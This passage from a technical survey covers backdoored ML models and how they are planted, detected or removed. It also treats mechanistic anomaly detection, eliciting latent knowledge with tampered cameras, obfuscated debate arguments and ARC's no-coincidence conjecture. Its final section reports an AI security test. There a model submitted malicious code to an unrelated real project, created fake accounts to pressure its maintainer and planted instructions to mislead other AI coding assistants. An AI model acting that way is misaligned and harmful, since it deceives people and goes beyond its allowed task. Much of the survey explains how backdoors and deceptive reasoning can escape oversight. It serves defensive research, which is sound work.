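| Signatures | Black-box | One-way functions | Any | Outsiders cannot activate it, even after seeing examples |
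| Fourier features | White-box | Worst-case lattice problems are hard | One hidden layer with random cosine units | Below 1 |
| Random ReLUs | White-box | Sparse PCA is hard | One hidden layer with random weights | No proven advantage |
| Obfuscation | White-box | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | Any, if honest trainers also obfuscate | Outsiders cannot activate it, even after seeing examples |
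| Sparse directions in trained weights | White-box, compared with noise-added models | Sparse PCA is hard | Image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Not established; attack success of 61 to 99.6 percent |
| Compressing first layer | White-box, with unlimited computation | None for concealment; hard lattice problems for strength | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | About $2^{n/m}/(\beta\sqrt{nm})$ |

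## Defending against backdoors and planted errors

The theorems on undetectable backdoors describe a bank that has to judge a whole model in advance. But a backdoor does harm only when someone uses it, and by then the bank has the altered application as well as the model. The bank may also be able to get sound decisions without learning whether the consultancy cheated, or to restrict how the consultancy builds the model.

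### Judging one input at a time

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats detecting a backdoor at the moment of use as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both players know a class of yes-or-no functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and the attacker also knows the defender's method.

1. The attacker picks a source of inputs and an honest function $f$ from the class.
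2. A random draw from that source fixes the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to decide which. The defender can read the function in full and run it on more inputs from the source.

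A defender who guesses wins half the time, and a class is defendable if the defender can win almost always. In Głuch and colleagues' game for transferable attacks, by contrast, the attacker picks the inputs but not their source, so results about one game don't directly carry over to the other.

The attacker has to commit to $f$ before learning the trigger, and without this rule defence can be impossible. Suppose each function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew $x^*$ in advance could pick the $f$ that answers 1 only on $x^*$, and an $f^*$ that answers 1 only on some other random input, in effect putting a backdoor into the honest function and then removing it. The two functions disagree on just two inputs. Whether the defender is given $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, it sees a function with a single 1 in a random place and an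 unrelated random input. Even a defender with unlimited computation therefore can't do better than random guessing, although the class is about as simple as possible.

With unlimited computation, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, $d$. The best winning probability that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\bigl(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost always exactly when $\varepsilon=o(1/d)$, meaning that $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than $1/d$.

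To see why the attacker wins when $\varepsilon$ is larger, suppose $f$ randomly labels $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Such inputs exist by the definition of VC dimension. Reversing the trigger's label changes only a fraction $1/d$ of the labels, and the result is another random labelling.

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the defender can win by predicting what $f$ would have answered on the suspect input. The defender runs the given function on a sample of other inputs and predicts from those answers alone. A method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth makes this prediction from $m-1$ examples with an error rate of at most $d/m$. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the given function's actual answer.

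The samples have to be large enough for good predictions but small enough that most miss the few inputs on which $f^*$ differs from $f$. Christiano and colleagues use about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples per sample, so that at most one sample in five contains such an input, and the majority vote makes those samples harmless. For a class with $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, each sample has 200,000 examples. Predictions from clean samples are wrong at most 0.5 percent of the time, and with enough votes the defender wins at least 98.5 percent of games.

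### Defenders with limited time

The Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth method takes exponential time. But some classes are efficiently learnable, which means a polynomial-time algorithm can find an accurate function from labelled examples, whatever their source. The defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions. Efficient learnability therefore implies efficient defendability, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below some inverse polynomial.

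Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can carry out any efficient computation, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker's honest function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its key. The backdoored function contains a "punctured" key, which gives the honest function's answer on every input except the trigger, and a separately stored, different answer for the trigger.

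If the stored answer were correct, the two circuits would compute the same function, and obfuscation would make them indistinguishable. Storing the wrong answer makes no noticeable difference, because the right answer looks like a random bit to anyone who has only the punctured key. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, since these circuits have a polynomial VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ is only $2^{-n}$. A defender with the original key would also almost always win, by computing the right answer and comparing it with the stored one.

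Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only needs to run the tree once and count how many different bits it reads. Suppose $f$ reads $k$ bits of the trigger and $f^*$ reads $k^*$. Every input that matches the trigger on all of those bits reaches the same two leaves, so $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on it. At least a fraction $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of inputs match, so

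$$2^{-(k+k^*)}\le\varepsilon,$$

and at least one of the two paths must be long. A tree with few leaves rarely sends a random input down a long path, and the trigger is random as far as $f$ is concerned. The long path is therefore almost certainly in $f^*$. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon$ below $10^{-10}$, a defender who rejects whenever the tree reads 17 or more bits wins at least 99 percent of games.

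Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its answer instead of relearning the function. Extending it to other classes may be difficult. For Boolean formulas, a defender might look for a gate that almost never receives some combination of inputs when the formula is run on random inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats this check. The formula differs from the honest one on a single input, but on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination at least one-eighth of the time.

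Christiano and colleagues are interested in mechanistic defences because they study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when it finds cues that it is in training. They find defences based on learning unsatisfying for that purpose, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. The analogy is imperfect because the backdoor trigger is random, whereas the inputs on which a deceptive system misbehaved would depend on its architecture and training data.

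### Correcting errors without looking for them

For some functions, a user can get correct answers from a program with planted errors without locating them. Suppose a program $f$ is meant to compute a linear function $L$ on lists of numbers modulo a prime, so that $L(x+r)=L(x)+L(r)$. The program is right on 99 percent of inputs. An attacker chose the other 1 percent, which includes the input $x$ the user cares about.

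The user avoids running the program on $x$. Instead, they pick a random list $r$ and compute

$$f(x+r)-f(r).$$

If the answers at $x+r$ and $r$ are both right, their difference is $L(x)$. Since $r$ is uniformly random, so is $x+r$, even though the attacker chose $x$. Each query hits a planted error with probability 1 percent, so one round is wrong at most 2 percent of the time. A majority vote over five rounds is wrong at most about once in 13,000 times, and over 21 rounds less than once in ten trillion. Even an attacker who knows the method and has unlimited computing power cannot get around it without predicting $r$.

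Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed this idea into a theory of self-correcting programs in 1990. It applies to any function whose value at one point can be computed from its values at random points, a property called random self-reducibility. For example, Richard Lipton showed that $d+1$ queries are enough to self-correct a polynomial of degree $d$ over a large enough finite field.

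Experts used to derive such identities by hand. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, automated the search and found identities for 43 of 80 test functions using linear regression, and for 64 when language-model agents suggested what to query. One was the first known identity for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function $\sigma$ used in neural networks:

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{\sigma(x+r)\,(1-\sigma(r))}{\sigma(x+r)+\sigma(r)-2\,\sigma(x+r)\,\sigma(r)}.$$

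But an identity for one component doesn't provide one for the whole network, and the bank has no exact identity for predicting who will repay a loan.

### Removing backdoors without detecting them

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) adapt self-correction to machine learning, where the true labels may follow a simple rule only approximately. They compare their method to hand washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

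The aim is for the defender's final answers to be essentially the same whichever model the attacker supplied, provided that the model is accurate enough on average. The defender can query the suspect model and may also use some honest labelled examples. The defender can easily check average accuracy with honest examples, and so has to trust only an assumption about the true labels. The method must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could discard the suspect one and train a replacement.

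For functions of $n$ random bits, the defender can rebuild the entire model. If each bit is written as $+1$ or $-1$, any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. A function is $\tau$-heavy if every parity in the sum has a weight of at least $\tau$ in absolute value. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits.

The defender queries the suspect model using the algorithm behind the Goldreich–Levin theorem, which finds all parities with large weights. If the model is accurate enough, its errors cannot shift any weight by more than $\tau/3$. Parities in the true function therefore keep weights of at least $2\tau/3$, while all others have weights of at most $\tau/3$, so the attacker can't change which parities the defender finds. The defender then estimates the weights of those parities from honest examples and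 discards the suspect model.

Removing a backdoor this way can be much faster than learning from examples alone. Noisy parity, for instance, seems infeasible to learn from random examples but is easy for anyone who can choose the queries. For functions of degree $\log_2 n$, removing the backdoor takes polynomial time, while the standard learning method takes about $n^{\log n}$ time. But the suspect model must already be extremely accurate. With 100 input bits, the theorem requires an error rate of at most 1 in 360,000.

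For real-valued data, the defender can correct one answer at a time. The formula $f(x+r)-f(r)$ no longer works, because data such as ages and incomes lie in a limited region, and $x+r$ may fall outside it or in a part that the attacker has corrupted. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead pick two points on a line through $x$ so that each point, on its own, is uniformly distributed over the region. They fit a line to the model's answers at the two points, extend it to $x$ to get an estimate, and take the median of several such estimates.

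The method magnifies the model's ordinary errors. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, centred on $x$. A random point lies within distance 1/2 of the centre with probability $2^{-n}$, so both points are nearly always close to the surface and therefore close to each other. Extending the line back to the centre multiplies any error by a factor of order $n$. With 100 input numbers, the theorem guarantees an answer within 1 unit only if the suspect model is within 0.0005 units on most inputs.

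| True labels are close to | Honest examples | Queries | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $\tau$-heavy function of $n$ bits | Polynomial in $1/\tau$ | Polynomial in $n$ and $1/\tau$ | The suspect model's squared error must be at most $\tau^2/36$ |
| A linear function of $n$ numbers | None | Independent of $n$ | Errors grow by a factor of order $n$ |
| A linear function plus harmless noise | Some | More than in the basic method | Errors grow by a factor of about $n^{0.9}$ |
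| A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ numbers | None | Proportional to $d$ | Errors can grow by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$ |

In the basic method for linear functions, the attacker can still push an answer anywhere within the margin of error. The version for harmless noise measures this bias on honest examples and subtracts it. For polynomials the magnification is severe, around 700 million for 100 numbers and degree 3, ignoring constants.

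No method of this kind works for every source of data. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that if the inputs can come from any distribution, a learner who can make queries has essentially no advantage over one who sees only random examples. If the labels follow no pattern, querying the model on one input gives no information about the others. The bank therefore needs to know something about how repayment depends on the application. If the rule is linear, the bank could train its own model from a number of examples roughly proportional to $n$, so the method's advantage is modest.

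### Noise and further training

In random smoothing, a more familiar defence, the bank adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to an application several times and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that, for any model, two inputs much closer together than $\sigma$ then get almost the same answer, so a backdoor that relies on such small changes stops working. If the true labels also vary smoothly, average accuracy falls only slightly, though the loss grows with $\sigma$.

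An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can plan for it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would let the signature backdoor survive noise much smaller than the change that activates it. Smoothing also ensures only that nearby inputs get similar answers, which may all be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker targeting one applicant can corrupt the model's answers on every input close to that application without noticeably changing overall accuracy. Self-correction avoids this problem because it queries random points from the whole region.

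Smoothing with enough noise to mask the Fourier-feature backdoor's secret key would probably also ruin the model, because these networks are so sensitive to noise. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes working code for this backdoor but reports no tests of whether it survives smoothing or further training.

The bank could also try to disrupt the backdoor by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the bank's own data. In experiments on image classifiers, Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the attack's success inconsistently and was unreliable as the only defence.

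In theory, an attacker can block fine-tuning completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that has the same outputs but on which gradient descent has no effect. The converted network has one extra layer and at most a constant factor more weights. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the output responds to a small change in that weight alone. The converted network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight doesn't change the output, so every gradient is zero. But a bank that tried to fine-tune it would notice that nothing changed, and might well return the model. It is not yet known whether the white-box undetectable backdoors can be made to survive gradient descent.

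### Restricting the maker

Several of the undetectable backdoors, including the one that Bogdanov and colleagues hide in a compressing first layer, depend only on the trainer's control of the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues list three ways to remove that control. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it sampled them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest.

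If training never adjusts the random weights, the bank can compare them with the agreed numbers. A first layer that compresses its inputs will still contain keys by chance, but the trainer can no longer choose one in advance and has no efficient way to find one.

Public randomness doesn't prevent the trainer from changing other parts of the model. For that, the bank can demand a certificate, a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The two measures block different backdoors:

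| Backdoor | Public random numbers alone | Certificate of training alone |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Not blocked | Blocked |
| Fourier features | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Random ReLUs | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Obfuscation | Not blocked | Blocked |
| Sparse directions in trained weights | Not blocked | Blocked, if it covers every change to the weights |
| Compressing first layer | Blocked | Not blocked |
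| Poisoned training data | Not blocked | Not blocked, if the agreed data are already poisoned |

Together the two measures block everything in the table except poisoned data. But producing the certificate takes much more work than the training. The bank also needs to know which algorithm to ask for, and many clients hire a consultancy because they don't know that.

Poisoning the training data gives an attacker less power than controlling the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples makes the model respond to the secret trigger rule, the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is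 too hard to learn, the attack fails because the model can't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker and the defender both succeeded as the number of examples grew. When learning the rule meant solving a lattice problem, both did no better than chance. In practice, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and may get them only after an attack. The result also doesn't cover attackers who design the training inputs themselves around a secret key.

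Public randomness also protects against planted structure in mathematical problems. A setter who has to build a graph, a formula or a lattice table from coin flips that nobody controls cannot plant a clique, a solution or a trapdoor. This works even for the lattice tables in which a planted trapdoor leaves almost no statistical trace. The setter's own record of coin flips is not enough, because a dishonest setter could plant a clique in a graph and then write down the flips, one for each pair of vertices, that would have produced that graph.

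A solver could instead require the setter to supply a solution in a sealed envelope. That rules out problems the setter can't solve, but it admits every planted one, because whoever plants a solution already has it. A solver worried only about wrong answers can require a certificate for each answer. For example, anyone can check a satisfying assignment against its formula, regardless of who wrote the formula or whether the program that found the assignment has a backdoor. The bank has no such check for a loan decision, because nothing it can compute when it makes the decision proves that the applicant will repay.

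## Mechanisms and arguments that cannot be told apart

Most answers come without a certificate and rest on weaker evidence, such as a passed test, a camera picture or a long argument. A bad reason can sometimes produce the same evidence as a good one. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit research group, asks whether an efficient algorithm can always determine which of two quite different mechanisms produced a program's output.

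### Two ways to pass a primality test

Christiano's main example is the Fermat test, a quick check of whether a number $n$ is prime. The tester picks a random base $a$ below $n$ and computes the remainder when $a^{n-1}$ is divided by $n$. If $n$ is prime, the remainder is always 1. For $n=15$ and $a=2$, it is 4, so 15 is not prime.

The number 561 is $3\times11\times17$, yet it passes the Fermat test for every base that shares no factor with it. For such a base, Fermat's little theorem guarantees that $a^2$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, as does $a^{10}$ on division by 11 and $a^{16}$ on division by 17. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, $a^{560}$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by all three primes, and so by 561. Composite numbers with this property are called Carmichael numbers. A Carmichael number fails the test for any base that shares a factor with it, but if all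 its prime factors are large, such bases are too rare to find by chance.

Someone who used the Fermat test as their definition of "prime" might not notice the mistake for a long time. Below $10^{16}$ there are about 280 trillion primes and only 246,683 Carmichael numbers, so a random number that passes is almost certainly prime. Searching for a number with some further property is riskier. For example, no prime above 3 has digits that add up to a multiple of 3. A search for a number above 3 that has such a digit sum and passes the test for every base sharing no factor with it will therefore return the Carmichael number 561.

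### Happy people and tampered cameras

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. A planner uses the model to search for actions that lead to pictures people like. The model usually predicts smiling faces because an action would make people happy, but it also predicts them if the action would make the cameras show a fake picture.

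In Christiano's analogy, happy people correspond to primes, tampered cameras to Carmichael numbers, and predicted smiles to passing the Fermat test. Random actions hardly ever fake a convincing picture, but a planner that searches hard for actions that produce good pictures may find one that fakes them, especially if faking happiness is easier than causing it.

ARC hoped to catch this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which compares the computation behind a new prediction with those behind predictions made in training. Mark Xu explained on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the aim is to guarantee that a system uses the same kind of reasoning in unfamiliar situations as in familiar ones. The method can work only if an efficient algorithm can detect the difference between the mechanisms.

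If no such algorithm exists, the predictor cannot work out whether the faces are real. Rewarding it for honest answers would then be useless, because training cannot teach a model to compute something that no efficient algorithm computes. Reading its weights would fail for the same reason. Christiano finds this situation extremely strange, since the system could competently deceive everyone without knowing, in any ordinary sense, that it was doing so.

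### What better primality tests settled

Gary Miller and Michael Rabin found a fast test that detects Carmichael numbers by also checking the powers that lead up to $a^{n-1}$. Modulo 561, $2^{140}$ leaves a remainder of 67 and $2^{280}$ leaves a remainder of 1, so 67 is a square root of 1. Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and $-1$, so 561 must be composite. For any odd composite number, at least three quarters of all bases show that it is composite, so the chance that 20 random bases all miss it is less than one in a trillion.

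Efficient algorithms can therefore tell primes from Carmichael numbers, so the pair isn't a counterexample to the idea that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently. When Christiano wrote about the problem, ARC had no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that no known efficient algorithm could tell apart. The lack of an example is weak evidence for the idea, partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to say what would count as one.

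The history of primality testing is also less reassuring than its outcome, because mathematicians knew about Carmichael numbers for more than 60 years before anyone had a fast test that caught them. A learning algorithm might likewise discover the Fermat test without discovering the more complicated Miller–Rabin test. An automatic way to turn the first into the second would have to find something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers, which Christiano calls a tall order. He put the chance at about 20 percent that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetectable camera tampering. The claim remains a conjecture without an exact statement, and the link between cameras and prime numbers is only an analogy.

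A good test may also exist without a defender being able to find it, as with the obfuscated circuits in the defendability game.

If distinct mechanisms can't always be told apart, one alternative is to make the cameras so hard to tamper with that doing the job properly is easier. ARC worries that the most capable AI systems would then look for ways to tamper, and that only the balance of physical power would stop them. A less demanding approach is to make accidental tampering impossible, then look for signs that the planner is deliberately trying to tamper. But a planner might find successful plans without distinguishing the two mechanisms.

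### Arguments with an error nobody can find

A judge who reads a long argument faces a similar problem. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. One system defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and its opponent picks one to challenge. They repeat this until a claim is simple enough for a human judge to check. Irving and colleagues proved that debaters with unlimited computation could settle questions far too hard for the judge to solve alone, because the honest debater could always steer the debate towards an error.

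Real debaters may be unable to find the error in an argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, so at least one step must be false, but neither knows which. The argument is also too long for anyone to find the error by checking steps at random.

A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A primality test quickly shows that it is composite. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and supports this with two further claims, that it has no factor below some number $X$ and that it has no factor above $X$. The honest debater knows that one of these is false, but a debater who could always pick the false one could factor the number by halving the range about 1,024 times.

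Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, all of them necessary and exactly one false. A judge who checks 100 random steps finds the error 1 percent of the time, and needs to check 5,000 to find it half the time. An honest argument of the same length passes every check, so 100 checks distinguish honest from dishonest arguments with an advantage of only 0.01. But if a wrong conclusion requires at least a tenth of the steps to be false, 44 random checks find an error 99 percent of the time.

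The judge can't reject every argument in which the opponent alleges a hidden error, because a dishonest debater can allege one in a correct argument. In the RSA example, the honest debater relies on a proof that the primality test works, and the dishonest one can reply that some step must be wrong without saying which. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, the judge is left with a long argument and a disagreement about how likely it is to contain an error.

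Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They were more concerned by their experiments with human debaters. For every physics question they were studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string, they could apparently construct a wrong argument that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. In two they mapped out, less than half of each argument contained around 30 claims, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident in a claim to favour the right side.

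They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose it if it were false, either because it is short or because it stays correct unless many steps fail. Debaters with unlimited computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Efficient debaters may be limited to MA, the class of problems for which a fast randomised checker can verify a complete written proof. The experiments and the RSA example support this view, but no theorem shows that errors in ordinary arguments can be this hard to find.

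### Putting a probability on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to find the error. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into claims. Another, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each claim. The prover then picks a claim to examine further and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. If the prover gets the direction right, it earns points in proportion to the estimator's error. If it gets the direction wrong, it loses points.

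Suppose the prover presents ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 percent probability of being true. If the judge can check the chosen claim directly, a prover that calls the estimate too low gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. A prover that chooses at random is right nine times out of ten, so it gains nothing on average. It can gain on average only if it knows more than the estimator about where the error is, and its choice would then reveal what it knew.

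The general theorem covers debates with $d$ rounds, $q$ claims in each round and a stability parameter $\rho$. It has two parts. An honest prover who knows the right answer to every claim, and whose argument is stable, can on nearly all questions expect to earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ points, whatever the estimator does. But for any prover, honest or not, some estimator limits its average earnings to

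$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where a smaller $\eta$ requires a larger estimator. If suitable arguments exist for nearly all questions, a prover trained to maximise its points against the best available estimator should therefore answer nearly all of them correctly.

The limit on dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability. Its proof starts with an estimator that guesses, then adjusts the estimator whenever the prover can find a pattern in its errors. After a limited number of adjustments, the prover can no longer distinguish the estimates from the truth on average. Each adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody could use this procedure on a question they can't already answer. The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would have to find it some other way.

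An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each claim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, however the errors are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong. If a random quarter are wrong, each supporting study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to change, so $\rho=4$. If a conclusion needs all ten of its claims, making a random one false gives each claim a 1/10 chance of being wrong and always overturns the conclusion, so $\rho=10$.

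Without stability, a dishonest estimator could reject a correct argument by giving each of the ten claims a probability of 90 percent. It would lose few points because it would be only slightly wrong about each claim. An honest estimator gives the same estimates when there is an error, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases and treats both arguments as unconvincing. This means a dishonest prover gains nothing from an obfuscated argument, but it also means an honest prover can't win with a long mathematical proof in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling such proofs separately, with a proof checker such as Lean.

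In a debate with ten claims per round and four rounds, an opponent who challenges claims at random reaches a single hidden error once in 10,000 debates. With $\rho=4$, prover-estimator debate needs about $4^4=256$ debates to give a useful training signal, ignoring constants. But the theorem's bound on the estimator's size is proportional to $q2^{3q}nd^2/\eta^2$, where $n$ is the length of the question. With $\eta$ as small as the honest prover's reward, that is more than $10^{17}n$ operations, many of which may be calls to the prover. Checking all 10,000 steps would take far less computation. The bound is useful only for much longer arguments with few claims per round, unless training finds smaller estimators than the one in the proof.

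The first version of the theorem, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined as co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

### Does every surprising structure have a reason?

Obfuscated arguments are a problem because a claim can be true even when no one can give a convincing reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that an apparently outrageous mathematical coincidence always has a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s, for example, there should be some explanation, even if not a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture.

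The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of $3n$ bits into a different string of $3n$ bits. A circuit has property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros produces an output that ends in $n$ zeros. With $n=20$, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and a random circuit should send about a million of them to outputs that do too. If the outputs behave like independent random strings, the chance that none does is

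$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n},$$

which for $n=20$ is about $10^{-455{,}000}$. ARC suggests building random circuits from $n^2$ layers of small gates, which allows at most about $10^{70{,}000}$ circuits of this size. We therefore wouldn't expect a single one of them to have the property by chance. Some do have it for a reason, such as the circuit that reverses every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

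ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier that takes a circuit and an advice string of polynomial length and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property $P$, some advice string makes the verifier accept.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice string does.

The advice serves as a reason by pointing to something unusual about the circuit that could give it the property. It does not have to prove that the circuit has the property. For example, a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has about a 37 percent chance of having the property, so the verifier has to accept this feature as a reason even though most such circuits lack the property.

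If the conjecture is true, every circuit with this surprising property has a reason that a computer can check quickly, though finding the reason might still be infeasible. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof of unsatisfiability. ARC's researchers, like most complexity theorists, believe that NP and coNP differ. Allowing errors on 1 percent of random circuits makes verification much easier, because the verifier can accept any circuit that looks unusual in a relevant way.

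For a circuit that somebody built on purpose, the advice can often be the constructor's own program together with the random bits it used, if the program is fast and this record is at least eight bits shorter than a description of the circuit. The verifier runs the program and checks that it produces the circuit. Fewer than 1 percent of random circuits can have such a short record, because there aren't enough short strings. Such advice would show that the circuit isn't random without explaining why it has the property. ARC acknowledges that, for this kind of reason, its formal conjecture is weaker than the idea behind it. The hard cases are circuits that no short record produces. Trained neural networks may be among them, since their training data usually take up far more space than the networks do.

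### Doubts about the conjecture

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* says in its discussion that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson suspects that a circuit with such a property might typically have it "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

One objection in the discussion is that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than the calculation that establishes them. A simple program may stop after exactly 100 steps for no further reason, and some true statements have proofs too long for anyone to write down. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that the principle concerns only coincidences so unlikely that we shouldn't expect one among all the cases of that size. Ten bits are enough to specify about 1,000 cases, so an event with a 1 percent chance should occur in about ten of them and needs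 no explanation. Property $P$ is so improbable that chance shouldn't produce it in any circuit. Hilton's reply answers the example of the program but doesn't show that the explanation must be short enough to check.

The 99 percent figure is also somewhat arbitrary. ARC's researchers suspect that the verifier could reject all but an exponentially small share of random circuits. Glauber De Bona proves in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

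Evidence in either direction is hard to get. Proving that some infinite family of circuits has the property wouldn't by itself refute the conjecture, because the proof could serve as advice for each circuit in the family. Eric Neyman of ARC pointed out that an indirect refutation remains possible, by showing that every verifier must miss some circuit. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, is probably unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they can't rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. In ARC's experiments with small circuits that have the property, the reason was immediately obvious, but that may not hold for large ones.

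*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) prepares a neural-network version of the conjecture, in which the surprising property is that no input in a large set makes every output negative. This version makes sense only if a random network treats different inputs almost independently. Dunbar and Aaronson show that very wide networks do so exactly when the nonlinear function applied at each unit averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The common function tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does so only if a constant is subtracted from it. Without that subtraction, deep random ReLU networks give nearly the same output for all inputs. The theorem doesn't settle whether the conjecture is true. If it is, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure inside a network, while if it is false, that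 would suggest that inscrutable networks can be common.

Even a true conjecture might not be enough to explain a trained network. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some behaviour just reflects the data. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words appear together, and there is nothing more to explain. But if ARC accepts such regularities without explanation, it needs a principled reason not to also accept "the model behaves well when asked to", which could be true of a deceptive model. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the group now intends to take only simple facts about the data as given and to explain everything the network computes from them.

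The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to a related conjecture that is easier to test. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, this "matching sampling principle" is that an algorithm that exploits a system's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports an algorithm that uses a network's weights to estimate its average output better than sampling does. The result is an average over networks with random weights, so it doesn't yet cover trained networks.

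## Detecting manipulation in deployed systems

The theorems on backdoors, planted structure and transferable attacks show that some traps escape every efficient detector. They imply that detectors in deployed AI systems will fail only if four further premises hold: real adversaries use such constructions, real tasks come from a fixed reference distribution, the detector is weaker than the attacker, and one miss is enough. None of these premises holds everywhere, and most of the failures that researchers measured in 2025 and 2026 have simpler causes.

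### Whether real adversaries build such traps

Attackers have little need for cryptography when simpler methods work. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and it planted instructions meant to mislead other AI coding assistants. Hardness theorems don't explain why defenders might miss tricks like these.

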